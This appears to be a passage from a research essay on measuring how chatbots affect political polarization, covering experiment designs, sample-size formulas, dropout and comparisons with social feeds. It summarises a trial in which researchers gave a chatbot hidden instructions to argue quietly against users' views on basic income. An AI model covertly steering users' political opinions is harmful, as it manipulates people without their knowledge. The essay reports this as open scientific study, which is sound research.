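| People conform to a perceived norm | Her estimate of her party shifts, and her own view follows | Neither shifts | Her estimate shifts, and her own view follows |
| People respond to reasons, whoever gives them | Both shift | Her own view shifts as much as after the posts, but her estimate does not | Both shift |
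| People discount a company's chatbot | Both shift | Her own view shifts a little, but her estimate does not | Both shift less than after the posts |
| People trust a chatbot as a neutral expert | Both shift | Her own view shifts more than after the posts, but her estimate does not | Her estimate shifts more than after the posts |

The most informative result would be how far the assistant's answer changes the reader's view. If it changes her view as much as the posts do, the lack of peer information in a chat offers little protection against polarization. The prediction in all four rows is that the assistant's answer will not change her estimate of her party's opinion. If her estimate shifts anyway, she may be treating the answer as a summary of what everyone has written, or assuming that her party agrees with her new opinion.

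The six posts also come from six different people, while the assistant is a single speaker. Another group could read the same posts from strangers whose party is unknown. If those posts have as much effect as posts from the reader's own party, the number of speakers matters more than their party.

Attitude questions alone may miss changes in how people treat one another, so it is useful to measure behavior too. In one experiment from *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,069 Democrats and Republicans talked for five minutes with a chatbot that either spoke as a typical member of the other party or debated whether cats are better than dogs. They then chose between a three-minute conversation with a real person from the other party and three minutes of reflecting on their own death, and had to do whichever they chose.

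### Why a mediation analysis is not enough

Researchers often try to explain an effect with mediation analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much of the effect passed through an intermediate step. Here, that step would be the reader's estimate of her party's views. Because nobody would assign these estimates at random, the analysis would face the same objection that a referee raised to the Bluesky trial.

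Suppose 100 people read the posts. Fifty find the arguments convincing and move 2 points. Each of them then assumes that her party agrees with her, and raises her estimate of its position by 2 points as well. The other fifty change neither answer, and neither does anyone in the comparison group. On average, the posts have raised both measures by 1 point, and every person's estimate has changed by exactly as much as her own view. A mediation analysis would attribute the entire effect to the perceived norm, even though the arguments caused all of the change in views and the estimates changed afterward.

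A better test would change the estimates directly by showing a random half of each group accurate survey figures for their party after they read the slanted case. If people had moved because of what they thought their party believed, the figures should undo much of the change among those who read the posts or the summary, but have little effect on those who read the assistant's own answer. If the arguments had persuaded them, the change should remain in all three groups. One weakness is that readers who learn that the posts gave a false picture of their party may also start to doubt the arguments in them.

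### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued quietly

A single session cannot show whether small influences build up over months of ordinary use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) comes closest to testing this. The researchers built a chatbot service with web search, voice and a phone version, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. People who already used AI could import a summary of their preferences from their old chatbot. After four weeks of getting used to the service, 3,160 participants were randomized into the trial.

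For the next eight weeks, some participants had a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The instructions were to raise the subject only when a conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or household finances. The other participants had an unmodified chatbot. At the end, some of this second group had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their mind on the issue.

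| | Eight weeks of quiet argument | One open argument |
|---|---|---|
| Shift toward the chatbot's side | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Change in position on a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (not significant) | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the argument | 54 words | 212 words |

The chatbot rarely had a chance to argue its position on basic income. It brought up the topic in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the participants it was supposed to influence never saw a mention of it. After five weeks, only a third of these participants had encountered the topic, so Velez and colleagues added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Without these changes, that 40 percent would have been higher. The chatbot would have had even fewer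 chances to discuss abortion, which came up in 0.04 percent of conversations, or immigration, which came up in 0.3 percent.

Rarity explains only part of the quiet chatbot's smaller effect. Assignment to that chatbot raised the share of people who heard its argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 SD on those who heard it, only a fifth of the effect of the open argument. People whose earlier conversations suggested many openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often as those with few, but their views shifted no more.

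The effect may also have faded quickly. It was 0.099 SD among people who had a suitable conversation in the 24 hours before the final survey, though they were not a random group. The effect showed no sign of growing across seven weekly surveys. This fits the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which certainty did not increase with repeated agreement. In contrast, when the researchers asked people to have a conversation about social media, opinions shifted by 0.17 SD, and 0.10 SD of that shift remained three weeks later.

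The trial measured a policy attitude, not affective or perceived polarization. Its result still bears on issue polarization, because the chatbot argued for basic income with opponents and against it with supporters. Opponents moved 0.057 SD toward the other side and supporters 0.022 SD, so the distance between them shrank by about 0.08 SD. A chatbot that quietly agreed with everyone would push the two groups apart, but it would have equally few openings to do so. The researchers chose an issue on which few people have firm opinions, and they expect smaller effects on a more divisive one.

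### How many people a trial needs

Effects this small call for very large trials. The usual standard is 80 percent power at the 5 percent level. This means that a trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, and a 5 percent chance of reporting one when none exists. For two groups of equal size, the number of people each group needs is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² = 15.68 ÷ *d*²

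where *d* is the effect in standard deviations. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5 percent level and the 80 percent power. Halving the effect quadruples the sample.

| Effect to detect | People per group | Total for two groups | Total for an interaction of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 SD | 390 | 780 | 3,140 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 | 3,140 | 12,540 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,270 | 12,540 | 50,180 |
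| 0.03 SD | 17,420 | 34,840 | 139,380 |

An interaction is a difference between two effects. For example, a slanted case might change a reader's estimate of her party more when it comes from posts than when it comes from an assistant. To test this, researchers must compare four averages, each based on a quarter of the sample. This doubles the margin of error, so they need four times as many people for the same precision. The three-source experiment depends on comparisons of this kind.

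Many planned studies are too small. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a six-month trial with 600 to 900 people in three groups. One group would have no access to the study's chatbot, one would use it freely, and one would use a version instructed to present several perspectives. Groups of 200 to 300 people can reliably detect only effects of about 0.23 to 0.28 SD or more, several times the effect of six months of reranked feeds. Testing many outcomes requires even more people. Detecting an effect of 0.3 SD with 90 percent power takes about 230 people per group for a single test, but Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 because they used a stricter significance threshold to allow for multiple tests.

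Surveying people before the trial as well as after it reduces the required sample to 1 − *r*² of its original size, where *r* is the correlation between earlier and later answers. With a correlation of 0.8, detecting an effect of 0.05 SD takes about 4,500 people instead of 12,540. Attitudes toward parties and policies are stable enough for this to work. In the trial of the quiet chatbot, the estimate had a standard error of 0.018 SD, whereas a simple comparison of final answers from the same 2,566 people would have had one of about 0.040. Even so, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 SD or more.

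### Access, dropout and self-selected use

Trials of access compare people who have a chatbot with people who do not. Such trials are still possible in the United States, where 49 percent of adults in a March 2026 survey had not used AI in the past week (Ipsos, 2026). But researchers cannot keep the comparison group away from free chatbots for six months. If 70 percent of the people offered a chatbot use it and 30 percent of the others find one on their own, the measured difference will be only 40 percent of the true effect, and the trial will need about six times as many people to detect the effect. Many users would also use the chatbot very little. Of the survey respondents who had used AI in the past week, 34 percent did so on only one day, and 62 percent used it for one or two quick tasks on their busiest day.

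Alternatively, researchers could give everyone the same chatbot and vary its default behavior, such as how readily it agrees or whether it remembers earlier conversations. Thaler and Wang (2026), in *AI-Induced Confirmation Bias*, have registered a short experiment of this kind. Participants discuss their politics with an AI interviewer, then make forecasts with an AI assistant that either can or cannot see the interview. This design avoids the problem of people finding chatbots on their own, but it measures the effect of a setting and provides little evidence about how users would differ without a chatbot.

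Long trials lose participants. In the six-month feed trial by Stray and colleagues, 17,095 people installed the browser extension, 9,386 stayed long enough to be analyzed, and 3,739 answered the final survey. With the same losses, a trial that needed 12,540 responses to its final survey would have to start with about 57,000 people. The quiet chatbot's trial kept 81 percent of its participants to the end, but the researchers paid them for regular use and admitted only those who were active in the first four weeks.

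The larger danger is that different kinds of people leave each group. If a chatbot that challenges its users' views has ten users, five of them 2 points from the midpoint of a scale and five 4 points from it, their average distance is 3. If two of the more extreme users get annoyed and quit, the average falls to 2.75, although nobody has changed their mind. The quiet chatbot's users were 0.11 SD less inclined than others to keep using the service, so this could happen even with mild disagreement. Researchers can reduce the problem by surveying everyone they assigned, including people who stopped using the chatbot.

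Researchers should also avoid comparing heavy users with light ones. In a four-week trial with 981 people, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the assigned chatbot versions had an overall effect on psychosocial outcomes. Yet people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. The same problem arises in politics, because users who argue with a chatbot about immigration probably had strong opinions beforehand.

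Access may be easier to control in a trial of a tool that helps people vote. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly gave Californians either a chatbot or a conventional digital voter guide, then surveyed them three times around the November 2024 election. Both tools drew on official information about the ballot measures, so the comparison isolates the effect of the format. Those given the chatbot became better at answering detailed questions about the measures. A similar trial could add questions about how participants expect each party's supporters to vote, which would show whether the format affects perceived polarization.

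### Changing both media in one trial

To compare feeds with chatbots fairly, researchers would have to study both in the same sample, over the same months and with the same questions. They could pay one group to give up feeds, another to give up chatbots and a third to give up both, while a fourth changed nothing. The first two groups would show which medium has the larger effect. The third would show whether the effects add up, as the net-effect formula assumes. Records of how people spent the freed time would give an estimate of displacement.

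If giving up feeds lowered polarization by 0.05 SD and giving up chatbots lowered it by 0.02 SD, the trial would need about 70,000 people to detect the difference reliably. Surveying participants beforehand would reduce that to about 25,000 if their answers before and after the trial had a correlation of 0.8. A smaller trial might still show that both effects are tiny, but not which is larger.

Chatbots may also change during a trial. If an update reaches every group at once, the comparison between groups remains fair, but the result averages the effects of two versions. If each version ran for half the trial, an effect of 0.06 SD before the update and none after it would show up as 0.03 SD, which is accurate for neither version. Researchers could ask the chatbot a fixed set of political questions every week to find out when it changed, or avoid the problem by using a model they control.

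Velez and colleagues took the second approach, which let them write the instructions and count the mentions of basic income in 92,308 conversational sessions. However, participants used an unfamiliar service and knew they were in a study. Only companies such as OpenAI and Google can change the default behavior of the chatbots that people already use, and they could do so for enough users to detect an effect of 0.03 SD. For outsiders to trust the result, the company would have to let them choose the outcomes in advance and give them a record of every change to the model. They would need the record because a company may change its system during a study, as Facebook did when it temporarily changed its ranking during the 2020 trials.
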